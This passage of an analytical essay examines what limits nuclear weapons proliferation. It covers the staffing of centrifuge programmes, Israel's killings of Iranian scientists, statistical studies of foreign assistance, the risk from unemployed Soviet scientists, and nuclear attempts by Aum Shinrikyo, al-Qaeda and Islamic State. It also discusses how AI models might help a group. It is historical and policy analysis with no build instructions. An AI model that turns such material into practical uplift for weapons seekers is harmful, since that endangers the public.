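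But Kemp told MIT News that one hard part remains, because states "must know how to run a research and development program". Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of their own politics, bureaucracy and culture. Kemp therefore agrees with Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer about the remaining obstacle, and disagrees mainly about how many countries still face it. He expects it to stop only a small subset of future attempts, but in Hymans's list, states that face it account for most of the attempts since 1970.

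The two lists contain different countries. Kemp's includes some, such as Italy and Sweden, that developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. These countries already had laboratories and engineering firms, so their success with small teams is not good evidence that a small team would be enough everywhere. A few dozen competent people can do a great deal if they also have suppliers, repair shops, universities and a reliable electricity grid, which a count of the project's staff leaves out.

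Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish controls. The controls make a country do its own development work and solve its own problems, and they restrict access to better machines. Kemp thinks they can also make matters worse for a government that is already bad at research, and that this partly explains why Libya and Iraq failed. Jenkins adds that only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven of them stopped well short of a weapon. Many more could have tried. The main restraint on capable states seems to be that they don't want the bomb enough to accept the consequences.

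If a small staff can run an enrichment plant, as Kemp's work suggests, the plant's size alone no longer puts it beyond a rich terrorist group. But the staff would have to spend years developing the machines without being raided, and then keep them running. Libya had the money and the territory but could not do it. Theft still looks like the more realistic way for a group to get material, though the argument now rests less on the cost of a plant than on how hard it is to run a research programme in hiding.

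### Killing the scientists

If skilled people are the constraint, killing them should stop a programme or at least delay it for a long time. Israel has acted on that theory in Iran. It killed six scientists before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012. The last was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, killed in November 2020, whom Western and Israeli intelligence regarded as the architect of Iran's weapons programme.

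Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, notes that after Fakhrizadeh was killed, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment, more advanced centrifuges and less international monitoring if sanctions relief did not come. This expansion of enrichment shows that the killing did not intimidate the government. But Fakhrizadeh was important for his work on the weapon itself, and the expansion reveals little about whether that work suffered.

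The attacks of June 2025 were much larger. Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that on the first night of what became a twelve-day war, Israel killed nine of Iran's ten most senior nuclear scientists in their homes at the same time, and the tenth within hours. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, identifies 19 dead, including eleven whom the Israeli military named as targets. Nine of those eleven had worked on Amad, Iran's weapons project of the early 2000s, and six had been senior managers at SPND, the organisation that succeeded it. The Institute found no such links for the other eight. One was a scientist's wife, and another may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

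The eleven named targets had an average age of 60. Their experience would take decades to replace, but they had been able to pass it on over their long careers. Ten held university posts, and at least some had supervised dozens of graduate students.

Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. In an Associated Press report carried by Dawn, Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that losing the whole group had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", but analysts said that Iran had other scientists who could take over. An Iranian official said that hundreds could replace the dead. A year later, according to PressTV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026), Iran's delegation was still telling the International Atomic Energy Agency that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. But the president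 of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five of its scientists, acknowledged that their deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill.

The Institute makes the best case that these losses were different from the earlier ones. Iran could absorb isolated killings, but this time Israel removed a whole layer of managers at once, threatened to kill anyone who replaced them and offered rewards to informers. It also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. The Institute argues that because the organisation was so afraid of leaks, perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to fit together. Secrecy would then have made the programme more fragile, as it can with a terrorist group.

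Padovan applies to Iran MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that skill can die out with the people who hold it. Padovan expects a delay of years but not a permanent loss, because Iran has university departments across the country, possible help from Russia, and surviving scientists, whom it moved into guarded villas. This conclusion is sensible, although the article is careless about technology and at one point confuses enriched uranium with plutonium.

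The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, in a months-long campaign. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Institute, using satellite images, found that the strikes concentrated on weapons development sites and did little new damage to enrichment plants. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) adds that the strikes killed more people whom the Institute considers central to the programme. Military planners may have chosen these targets because they now saw weapons expertise as the weak point, or because there was little left to hit at the enrichment plants.

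American intelligence agencies, however, saw limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, though the setback could be greater than they estimated, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in Arab News. David Albright, who runs the Institute, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. In the version the Miami Herald (2026) printed, he said everyone agrees that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

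Former Israeli officials have since spoken openly about what survived. At a conference in July 2026, reported in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026), Avner Vilan said that Iran still had about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, working centrifuges and the expertise to continue. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, thought Iran could reach a weapons capability within weeks if it kept that stockpile and ran its advanced centrifuges, though she was not sure it would choose to. *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) reports a similar judgment made in November by the Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai, who said that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran kept the resources to rebuild it.

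These assessments disagree less than they seem to. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* warned in 2025 that commentators were confusing the time Iran needed to rebuild its programme with the time it needed to get one weapon. Shine's estimate of weeks depends on uranium and centrifuges, while Albright's doubts are about whether a finished device would work. Iran could be close to having the material and still be much less sure of having a working weapon than it was before June 2025.

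The attacks are a seriously flawed test of whether people are the constraint. Israel and the United States destroyed laboratories, records and factories as well as killing scientists, so nobody can isolate the effect of the deaths. Inspectors left the country, which makes any recovery hard to see. Iran has not openly tried to build a weapon, so its failure to produce one does not show that it can't. The evidence does rule out the extreme positions, because losing its leading weapons scientists did not end Iran's programme, and hardly anyone outside the Iranian government thinks the loss was trivial. This is consistent with Dennis's view that a lack of skill slows a programme without stopping it.

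### From a failed state to a small group

Libya failed despite spending enormous sums, and Iraq was delayed, in large part because producing fissile material is difficult. A group that stole the material would skip that step. Neither country ever reached the later stage of building a weapon with enough material for a bomb, so their failures are weak evidence about what a group could do with a stolen stock.

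The management problem would also affect a terrorist group, whose leader would have as much trouble as Saddam judging whether the specialists were making progress or only claiming to. Secrecy would make this worse, since the group could hardly ask an outside expert to review the work. The specialists would have strong reasons to hide bad news from an armed organisation, and they would probably have fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake.

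A small group would have some advantages over a dysfunctional state. It would have no rival agencies, and its members might be far more committed to the project than Libya's absent scientists were. Hymans counts such commitment as one of three conditions for good work, but a hunted organisation with an ideological leader would struggle to provide the other two, ample resources and freedom from interference.

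AI could help with some of these failures more than others. A leader who knew no physics could ask a model whether a specialist's report made sense, and Saddam had nothing comparable. The model would depend on what the specialist chose to report, so it would catch errors of reasoning more easily than lies about what happened in the workshop. In Libya, a model might have explained how to repair the broken equipment or protect it from the unstable power supply, but it could not have fixed staff absenteeism.

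A human recruit could do more, because an experienced weapons scientist can inspect the work in person. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns, in a report that WWBL quotes, that Iranian scientists may be willing to sell their expertise to states or non-state actors. But she told WHMI, which carried the same story, that the risk of nuclear terrorism remains low. If a group had stolen enough material, such a recruit could tell its leaders whether the rest of the team was competent.

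## Statistics on foreign assistance, training and mobile scientists

One country's history rarely shows why its nuclear programme succeeded, because countries differ in many ways at once. Pakistan had foreign help, a determined government and a metallurgist who had seen centrifuges working, and there is no way to test whether it would have succeeded without one of these. Political scientists have tried to address this by comparing most of the world's countries, year by year, to see whether those with more industry or more foreign help were more likely to get nuclear weapons.

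### How the comparisons work

Researchers first have to decide what counts as progress towards a weapon. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) distinguished three stages: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Jo and Gartzke's codebook (2006) for a similar study uses two: running a weapons programme and possessing weapons. Both studies found that countries were more likely to become nuclear powers if they had more developed economies and industries or faced threats to their security.

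Singh and Way used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year and how much each factor multiplies that chance. If a country's chance is one in 1,000 and a factor multiplies it by eight, it rises to one in 125.

The measures of capacity are crude because the model needs figures for every country. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) takes several of them from Singh and Way, including income per person and a yes-or-no measure of industry based on whether a country makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Jo and Gartzke include specialists in their measure, but infer their presence from a country's industries and research reactors instead of counting them. None of these figures shows whether a government can run a research project, which Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer consider the main obstacle.

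A bigger difficulty is that countries that want the bomb also look for help. Even if the help were useless, the countries receiving it would get the bomb more often than others, because more of them would be trying. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig found in earlier work that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country that shares an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. In *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, Spaniel (2022) suggests that governments opposed to proliferation sometimes help a potential proliferator partly to find out how capable it is.

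### Help with the most sensitive steps

Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counts help as sensitive if it involves designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or plants that can produce such material. Civilian reactors and scientific exchanges don't count. Twelve countries received sensitive help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the 140 or so others. North Korea, which also received help, first tested a weapon in 2006.

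Kroenig expects that foreign help can give a country a proven design, save it money and advance its programme so quickly that opponents have little time to object. It can also pass on tacit knowledge. For example, France trained Israeli scientists in its nuclear facilities and let Israelis observe its weapon tests, and Chinese technicians stayed at a Pakistani enrichment plant until it was fully working.

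To address the problem of motive, Kroenig controlled for factors such as long-running rivalries and alliances with nuclear powers, and repeated the analysis using only countries that had weapons programmes. He also matched each year in which a country had received help with a year from a similar country that had not. The ranges in the table come from Kroenig's published standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Sensitive help multiplies the yearly chance by | 95% range |
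|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8 | 2 to 28 |
| Countries with weapons programmes | 18 | 4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched cases | 48 | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

All three estimates are in the same direction, but their ranges are so wide that the size of the effect is largely unknown. The estimate for countries with weapons programmes is the most useful, because all of those countries wanted a bomb at least enough to start work on one. It is about half the estimate for all countries. This drop would be expected if motive explained part of the larger figure, but it could also be chance. Matching cannot fully remove the influence of motive, since no data set records how badly a government wanted the bomb.

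The result also depends mostly on three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan. It remains statistically significant if Kroenig leaves out any one of them, but not if he leaves out any two. Kroenig rightly says this is not surprising, since only one country that received help and got the bomb would then remain.

How Kroenig classifies countries matters for the same reason. The article's case studies present Egypt as having failed because it could not get substantial help, yet the article also lists Egypt as a recipient, for French assistance in 1980. The case studies can describe an unsuccessful country's help as too small, but the statistics count all sensitive help equally.

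Heavy industry had a larger estimated effect than foreign help. Countries above Kroenig's industrial threshold were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as similar countries below it. Kroenig concludes that scholars should pay less attention to which states want nuclear weapons and more to which can make them. But the same model implies that a long-running rivalry multiplies the chance by about 11, a larger effect than that of foreign help. The rivalry estimate is less precise, so it is only weak evidence that motive matters more than foreign help, but it doesn't show that motive matters less.

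The study's main limitation for the dispute over material and knowledge is that no country received a weapon design alone, so it cannot show how much knowledge of weapons helps a country without a way to make the material. All twelve recipients got help with producing fissile material. Only Israel, Pakistan and Libya are listed as also receiving a weapon design, and Libya never built a bomb. Kroenig cites a belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without China's plans, whereas Dennis thinks the Chinese gift had little effect on Pakistan's progress. By Kroenig's dates, China began transferring nuclear technology to Pakistan in 1981, and Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990.

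### Civilian help

Most of the world's nuclear training takes place in civilian programmes, which Kroenig's measure leaves out. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programmes increase the probability of proliferation.

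In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor appeared less likely to get the bomb, and in some versions of the analysis the difference was statistically significant. Kroenig suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by Nicholas Miller, also disputes the link between civilian programmes and weapons. *Supply to Deny* argues that supplying nuclear technology has helped governments prevent proliferation.

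These studies count different things. A cooperation agreement may cover technology, materials or know-how, while Kroenig records only whether a country ever had foreign help with a reactor. Civilian help may also have two opposite effects, since it trains people who could work on a bomb but makes their country dependent on suppliers who would object if they did. The choice of measure could easily determine which effect appears larger. The evidence on civilian help is therefore too mixed to show that trained people are the binding constraint.

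Prediction is a harder test than explaining the past, and these models have not done very well at it. PNNL, a US government laboratory, built forecasting models using Singh and Way's categories. So few countries were at any stage of proliferation that PNNL had to test the models on earlier years as well, and it acknowledged that they were not perfectly calibrated. Most of the variables that researchers in this field consider important do little to improve predictions of which countries will seek or get the bomb.

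### When help slows a programme down

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery thinks that foreign help often achieves little and can delay a programme. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he distinguishes acquiring a technology from using it and integrating it into an existing programme. Equipment and drawings from one country may be of little use in another that lacks the same suppliers, engineers and working habits. In his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me", Montgomery argued that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it.

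The main example is the Khan network, whose help may not have sped up Pakistan's program. According to Montgomery, Urenco had already abandoned the centrifuge design that Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue Khan's, and then had to change its other plans for enrichment. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Khan's machine took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simpler one themselves took an average of two.

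So Khan may have saved Pakistan no time, even though he had worked alongside the technology's pioneers. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because some countries in Kemp's study had much better industry than Pakistan and would have been faster with any design.

Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he sold them. His customers all used the same centrifuge parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. North Korea did better, choosing a superior design and soon making the parts itself. But its first test used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

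Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. This conclusion is more convincing about detection than about engineering. Libya exposed its programme by buying from a network that foreign agencies had infiltrated, but these purchases can hardly have slowed its engineers, who had made no progress on their own.

Kroenig and Montgomery reach different findings partly because they ask different questions. Kroenig asks whether a country with help is more likely to get the bomb than a country without it. Montgomery asks whether a country with help gets the bomb sooner than it would have done alone. This is closer to the idea of uplift but much harder to measure, since nobody can observe how the same country's programme would have gone without help.

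Kroenig and Montgomery also draw on cases with different kinds of help. Kroenig's result depends on China, Israel and Pakistan, where foreign governments supplied major parts of plants or built whole plants, and trained or sent staff. Montgomery's main evidence is a smuggling network that mostly sold parts and documents. Help may well succeed when it brings experienced people and working equipment to a country that can absorb them, and fail when it brings only drawings and components. Three successes are too few to establish this, but it fits the histories of the weapons laboratories, where documents saved less work than their readers had hoped.

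If so, an AI model falls between the two kinds of help, since it provides no plant or skilled staff but can answer questions. Montgomery expects AI to make little net difference to proliferation, because users will face the same barriers as before and governments can use AI to find secret programmes. The essay discusses AI mostly as a tool for detection and disinformation, and briefly mentions faster work on centrifuge components. It does not cover a model that trains its user, which might lower the tacit knowledge barrier that Montgomery's argument depends on.

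### The Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, governments feared that its weapons scientists would provide the kind of help that documents could not. According to Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb*, the United States and its allies realised that the former Soviet Union had unemployed weapons scientists as well as tons of unguarded fissile material. A group or hostile state might have been able to obtain both.

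The scientists had good reason to look for other work. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. A National Academies study gives $100 a month as the usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's pay. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, cite reports of hunger strikes and suicides among scientists, and say the number of researchers had fallen to about half its Soviet level by 1999.

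Western governments responded by paying scientists to do civilian research at home. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded one of the largest programmes, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in 1994. It gave grants only to teams that included weapons researchers. By the end of 2007 it had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785 million, or about $11,000 per participant.

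Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, studied whether the grants reduced the danger. Interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at Russian research institutes and universities between November 2002 and January 2003. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber reported that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

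The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, reports that 21 percent of the scientists surveyed were willing to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing, while experience of weapons-related research made no difference. Twelve percent of scientists with Western grants were willing, compared with 25 percent of those without. Ball and Gerber's conference paper on the survey adds that grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness.

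Ball concluded that "the programs work". That may be true, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who win Western grants probably have better prospects and more Western contacts than those who don't, and might be less interested in North Korea even without the grant. The 25 percent figure also combines scientists who never applied with those who applied and failed. A comparison with the unsuccessful applicants alone would be fairer, since they had wanted the same money. The finding about Russian grants is some evidence for Ball's view, because it suggests that winning grants does not by itself make scientists less willing to leave.

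The survey also missed the scientists who worried governments most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the 602 scientists came from "open" institutions that had never formally belonged to the military-industrial complex, although some did defence work. Gerber and Ball later surveyed 600 scientists at closed biological institutes, but they had to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers and didn't trust the results enough to include them in their 2008 article. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons designers would have answered the same way as the scientists at open institutions.

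Being willing to consider a job in Iran is also very different from agreeing to build a bomb there. The question was about working in the respondent's own field, which might not involve weapons.

### How many scientists sold their skills

Far fewer Russians seem to have sold weapons knowledge than the survey might suggest. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few weapons scientists had yet sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work in Russian cities as traders and handymen. Undetected sales would be missing from the record, but a large movement of scientists to hostile states would have been hard to hide.

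The grants probably explain only part of this restraint. Carrigan wrote fifteen years after the Soviet collapse that the programmes to re-employ scientists had made slow progress, so many people who might have sold their skills presumably held back for other reasons. Patriotism may have been one. Gerber had found in earlier interviews that many Russian scientists felt a duty to serve their country's interests, and in the 2002–03 survey a majority approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But physicists in one of Ball and Gerber's focus groups likened a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever work clients pay for. There may also have been few serious offers, though a survey of scientists cannot show how many governments were hiring.

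A few sales could still matter. In an assessment of the ISTC, the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage, and that scientists can pass on information without emigrating, either while travelling or over the internet. But Fuchs's reports went to a large and capable Soviet team, and how much damage one defector does depends a good deal on who receives the information.

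The conditions that produced the original fear have partly returned. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes how Russian scientists lost the political influence that might have protected the ISTC in Russia, partly because the security services had gained power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scientists began leaving again. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used publication records to estimate that about 2,500 had left in two years. The estimate covers every field and does not separately count people with weapons experience.

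Recent concern about scientists who carry knowledge abroad has focused more on missiles than on nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation refers to dozens of cases in which such transfers helped a state's missile programme. It considers missile engineering more vulnerable because nuclear weapon design theory is already widely published, while the engineering of reliable long-range missiles remains closely guarded.

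### Applying country data to groups

The cross-national data sets include no terrorist groups. A group has no national income, steel industry or power stations, so the models can't be used to estimate its chances. Kroenig's finding about heavy industry probably doesn't apply to terrorist groups, since a state would use much of that industry to produce material that a group would try to steal.

The closest parallel to a group with stolen uranium would be a country that received weapons-grade material but no help in producing its own. Kroenig's list contains no such country. Even Pakistan, which received Chinese uranium, also had help with enrichment. The statistics therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that a group with material would build a working device, a probability Bunn put at 40 percent.

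The evidence on scientists is more relevant, because one experienced person could provide most of a small group's expertise. But the figures Ball and Gerber report concern working for four governments, which could offer a salary, a home and a legal job. A terrorist group could offer money, but its recruits would have to live in hiding, so many of the scientists who would consider working for Iran would presumably refuse to join one.

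The ISTC had 69,218 participants, so the danger would remain even if very few were willing to work for a terrorist group. If the rate were one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be about 69 candidates. Only some of them would know anything useful about nuclear weapons, and the group would have to find one of those without first approaching someone who would report it.

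## Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

The best evidence on what stops terrorist groups from getting a nuclear weapon should come from those that tried, but hardly any have tried seriously. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, found that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had been more committed than any other group. Both had money, a fairly safe place to work and some scientists, but neither is known to have obtained fissile material. Islamic State, which governed the Iraqi city of Mosul for about three years, is a different case because it had strong radioactive sources within reach and apparently never used them.

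### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. He turned towards violence after the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 election. The Cult Education Institute's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* quotes Naruto Noda, a former member of the cult's "Ministry of Science and Technology", as saying that the cult began discussing a nuclear weapon around the start of 1993. Asahara at first asked his scientists only to look into the idea, but Noda thought he was serious about producing a weapon.

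Aum had more than 300 scientists. It approached graduate students and promised them money, modern laboratories and the freedom to do original research, which few of them could expect elsewhere. RAND calls many of these recruits second-rate, meaning they came from good universities but were not leaders in their fields. Most had also studied the wrong subjects for building a bomb, such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. Hideo Murai, who ran the science ministry, had a physics degree, but RAND found nobody who was clearly a nuclear physicist.

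The cult turned to Russia for what it lacked. It may have had 35,000 followers there at its height. In 1992 Asahara led a delegation to Moscow that met the vice-president and the speaker of parliament. Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. According to American congressional investigators, Aum recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member who visited Russia eight times in 1994, kept a notebook containing the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a figure of $15 million. A US senator said it was unclear whether these notes recorded real negotiations. Russia's nuclear energy minister refused to meet the cult.

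RAND can only guess why the Russians did not sell. They may have suspected that Aum was working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of arming a foreign religious sect. Or the cult's contacts, though senior, may not have controlled any weapons. Few buyers have had a better opportunity. Russian scientists were desperately short of money, and Aum had cash and introductions, but it obtained neither a weapon nor fissile material.

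Meanwhile, in 1993, Aum bought a sheep farm in Western Australia, where it planned to mine uranium and test chemical weapons. It found little uranium, and Australia refused to let key members back into the country. Even a rich deposit would have been little use without a way to enrich the uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Cult Was Studying How to Enrich Uranium, Paper Says*, a news agency story from April 1995, reports that police found documents on enrichment, marked "secret", in a member's car. There is no public evidence that the cult began to build an enrichment plant.

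A competent adviser could have told Asahara that a mine was a poor place to start, though he might not have listened. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Some members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for earthquake machines. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes the cult's failures to unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Hymans gives a similar account of Saddam's Iraq, except that Aum's scientists seem to have shared some of their leader's fantasies.

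The same leaders and scientists made the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, so bad management cannot fully explain the nuclear failure. Aum's scientists were better prepared for chemistry than for nuclear physics, and no chemical weapon needs an ingredient as scarce as fissile material. Asahara was also short of time, because he had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and according to RAND the chemical programme was much further along than the nuclear one. Skill, material and the deadline all favoured sarin, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most.

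Information seems to have been the easiest thing for Aum to get. In 2000, five years after the attack, Japanese police found that software companies linked to the cult had collected data, some of it classified, about nuclear facilities in several countries and kept files on 75 researchers. A spokesman said the cult wanted to know how to respond to accidents at nuclear plants.

### Al-Qaeda's search for uranium

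The fullest public account of al-Qaeda's efforts is *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010), a chronology by the former CIA officer who led the agency's task force on the subject. The nuclear part starts in late 1993 in Sudan, where al-Qaeda tried to buy supposedly South African uranium for $1.5 million.

Mowatt-Larssen and RAND both rely on Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who testified in a New York court in 2001, but they differ on whether he knew if the uranium sale went through. RAND reports that he did not know, while Mowatt-Larssen reports that he later heard that al-Qaeda had acquired the uranium and that a test in Cyprus had found it "genuine". Al-Fadl never saw what was in the container, so Mowatt-Larssen's version rests on hearsay. Even if that version is true, the "genuine" uranium may not have been highly enriched.

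RAND thinks swindlers repeatedly took advantage of al-Qaeda, whose buyers "weren't physicists", according to one person it quotes. Bin Laden's agent for nuclear purchases, Mamdouh Mahmud Salim, apparently fell for an offer of low-grade reactor fuel. Others sold the group "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that usually turned out to be imaginary or radioactive waste.

These frauds make it hard to separate a shortage of material from a shortage of skill. Al-Qaeda had no fissile material, partly because it had nobody who could recognise it. Models like Bunn's include expertise mainly in the building step, but al-Qaeda needed it even to get material. A physicist on the staff, however, would mostly have told bin Laden that the goods were worthless. The frauds could have kept al-Qaeda from a bomb only if somebody was also offering real material, and no public evidence suggests that anyone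 was.

Mowatt-Larssen dates the systematic effort from 1998, when bin Laden declared that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. That year al-Qaeda merged with Egyptian Islamic Jihad, whose members were more technically educated. Abdel Aziz al-Masri, whom Mowatt-Larssen calls the father of the nuclear programme, was a chemical engineer and explosives expert who had reportedly taught himself about nuclear matters. He therefore learned largely from the kind of material that a library, or now an AI model, can supply.

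### The Pakistani scientists and the Kabul documents

In the summer of 2001 al-Qaeda found someone with professional nuclear experience. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had run Pakistan's plutonium reactor at Khushab until the government forced him to retire because of his extremist sympathies. He then founded a charity with other retired scientists and officers. Mahmood later confessed that he and bin Laden had discussed around a campfire how al-Qaeda could build a nuclear device. When he advised that a weapons programme, with its billion-dollar plants for producing material, would be too hard for the group, bin Laden replied, "What if I already have it?"

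Mowatt-Larssen takes "it" to mean nuclear material. In RAND's less alarming version, which relies on press reports, bin Laden told Mahmood that he had, or could get, some radiological material from an Uzbek militant group, and Mahmood reportedly answered that it was unsuitable for a nuclear weapon. If both accounts are accurate, bin Laden had spent eight years looking for material and still did not know, until Mahmood told him, that this kind would not work.

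RAND doubts that Mahmood had the specialised knowledge to build a weapon, since running reactors is a different profession from designing bombs, though he might have helped al-Qaeda find people who did. Associates of A. Q. Khan reportedly rejected approaches from al-Qaeda, even though they were selling to Libya. Libya told American intelligence that it would have nothing to do with Mahmood's charity, which had offered to build weapons programmes for Libya.

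Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, at first dismissed American concern about the charity, saying "Men in caves can't do this," but agreed within the hour to act. He also told the CIA's director that his best nuclear expert, Khan, had assured him the charity posed no danger. Khan's own smuggling network came to light two years later.

After American-led forces invaded Afghanistan in late 2001, searchers in Kabul found documents that al-Qaeda had left behind. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security analysed one known as "Superbomb" and concluded that its contents "are not credible nuclear weapons designs". He said the device would not have worked as an atomic bomb even with plutonium. He found no evidence that the group had gone beyond theory, and noted that a builder would have to learn many manufacturing steps that the document omitted. Other papers suggested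 more sophisticated knowledge but contained errors, including references to a nonexistent substance called "Saturium".

The contrast with the Livermore physicists' design suggests how much training matters, since "Superbomb" could draw on more than thirty additional years of publications. But al-Qaeda probably destroyed or removed some of its documents, and RAND thinks that "Superbomb" may have been written only to teach members about nuclear weapons. If so, it was not representative of al-Qaeda's best work.

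Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort may have failed for lack of time rather than ability. Harmouch (2026) says in *The Washington Quarterly* that the group might have acquired or built a workable device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and obtained Pakistan's help. By then, the systematic effort had lasted only about three years. Successful states have typically needed much longer since 1970, though they also had to produce their own material. Al-Qaeda's failure in that time is therefore weak evidence that it could never have built a bomb.

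However, the evidence that the invasion interrupted real progress is much better for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Al-Qaeda had a laboratory in Kandahar and two trained biologists, who worked in separate networks and did not know about each other. Searchers found no comparable nuclear facility and no nuclear material. A British official told RAND that al-Qaeda "had too many projects running simultaneously".

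Al-Qaeda remained interested in nuclear weapons after losing Afghanistan. In the spring of 2003, according to Mowatt-Larssen, its Saudi branch and leaders in Iran were discussing the purchase of three supposed Russian nuclear devices. This time it enlisted a Pakistani specialist to check them, perhaps having learned from the earlier frauds. Saudi arrests that May broke up much of the network, and nobody has shown that the devices existed.

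### The cobalt in Mosul

When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, it gained control of two old radiotherapy machines containing cobalt-60, a strongly radioactive metal that hospitals use to treat cancer. Cobalt-60 could be used in a dirty bomb, but no quantity of it can produce a nuclear explosion. The case therefore has no direct bearing on how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, though it offers some evidence about whether armed groups use the materials they have.

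*Cobalt 60 Sources in Mosul* (2017), from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes how institute staff identified the sources in 2015, after a few months of research, and privately warned governments. Western intelligence agencies were worried too. According to a Washington Post story in the Valley News, Islamic State officials had boasted in late 2014 of obtaining radioactive material, and in early 2016 the group took over laboratories on the campus where the cobalt was stored, apparently to develop new weapons. But when Iraqi forces retook the area in 2017, they found the cobalt untouched in a storage room.

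The Independent also quoted an Iraqi health official who said of the group, "They are not that smart." The Institute for Science and International Security is more careful. Its best guess is that Islamic State never knew about the cobalt, perhaps because hospital and university staff kept quiet at considerable risk to themselves. It also suggests that the group's members may have lacked the skill to handle the sources safely, or that its leaders may have been busy elsewhere or thought a dirty bomb would not be destructive enough.

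If the group did not know about the cobalt, AI might have changed the outcome by improving its research, since the Institute's researchers learned of it from another continent. If it lacked the skill to use the cobalt, AI advice might have helped a little, though handling such a source would still have been extremely dangerous. If it did not want a dirty bomb, it would have ignored the advice.

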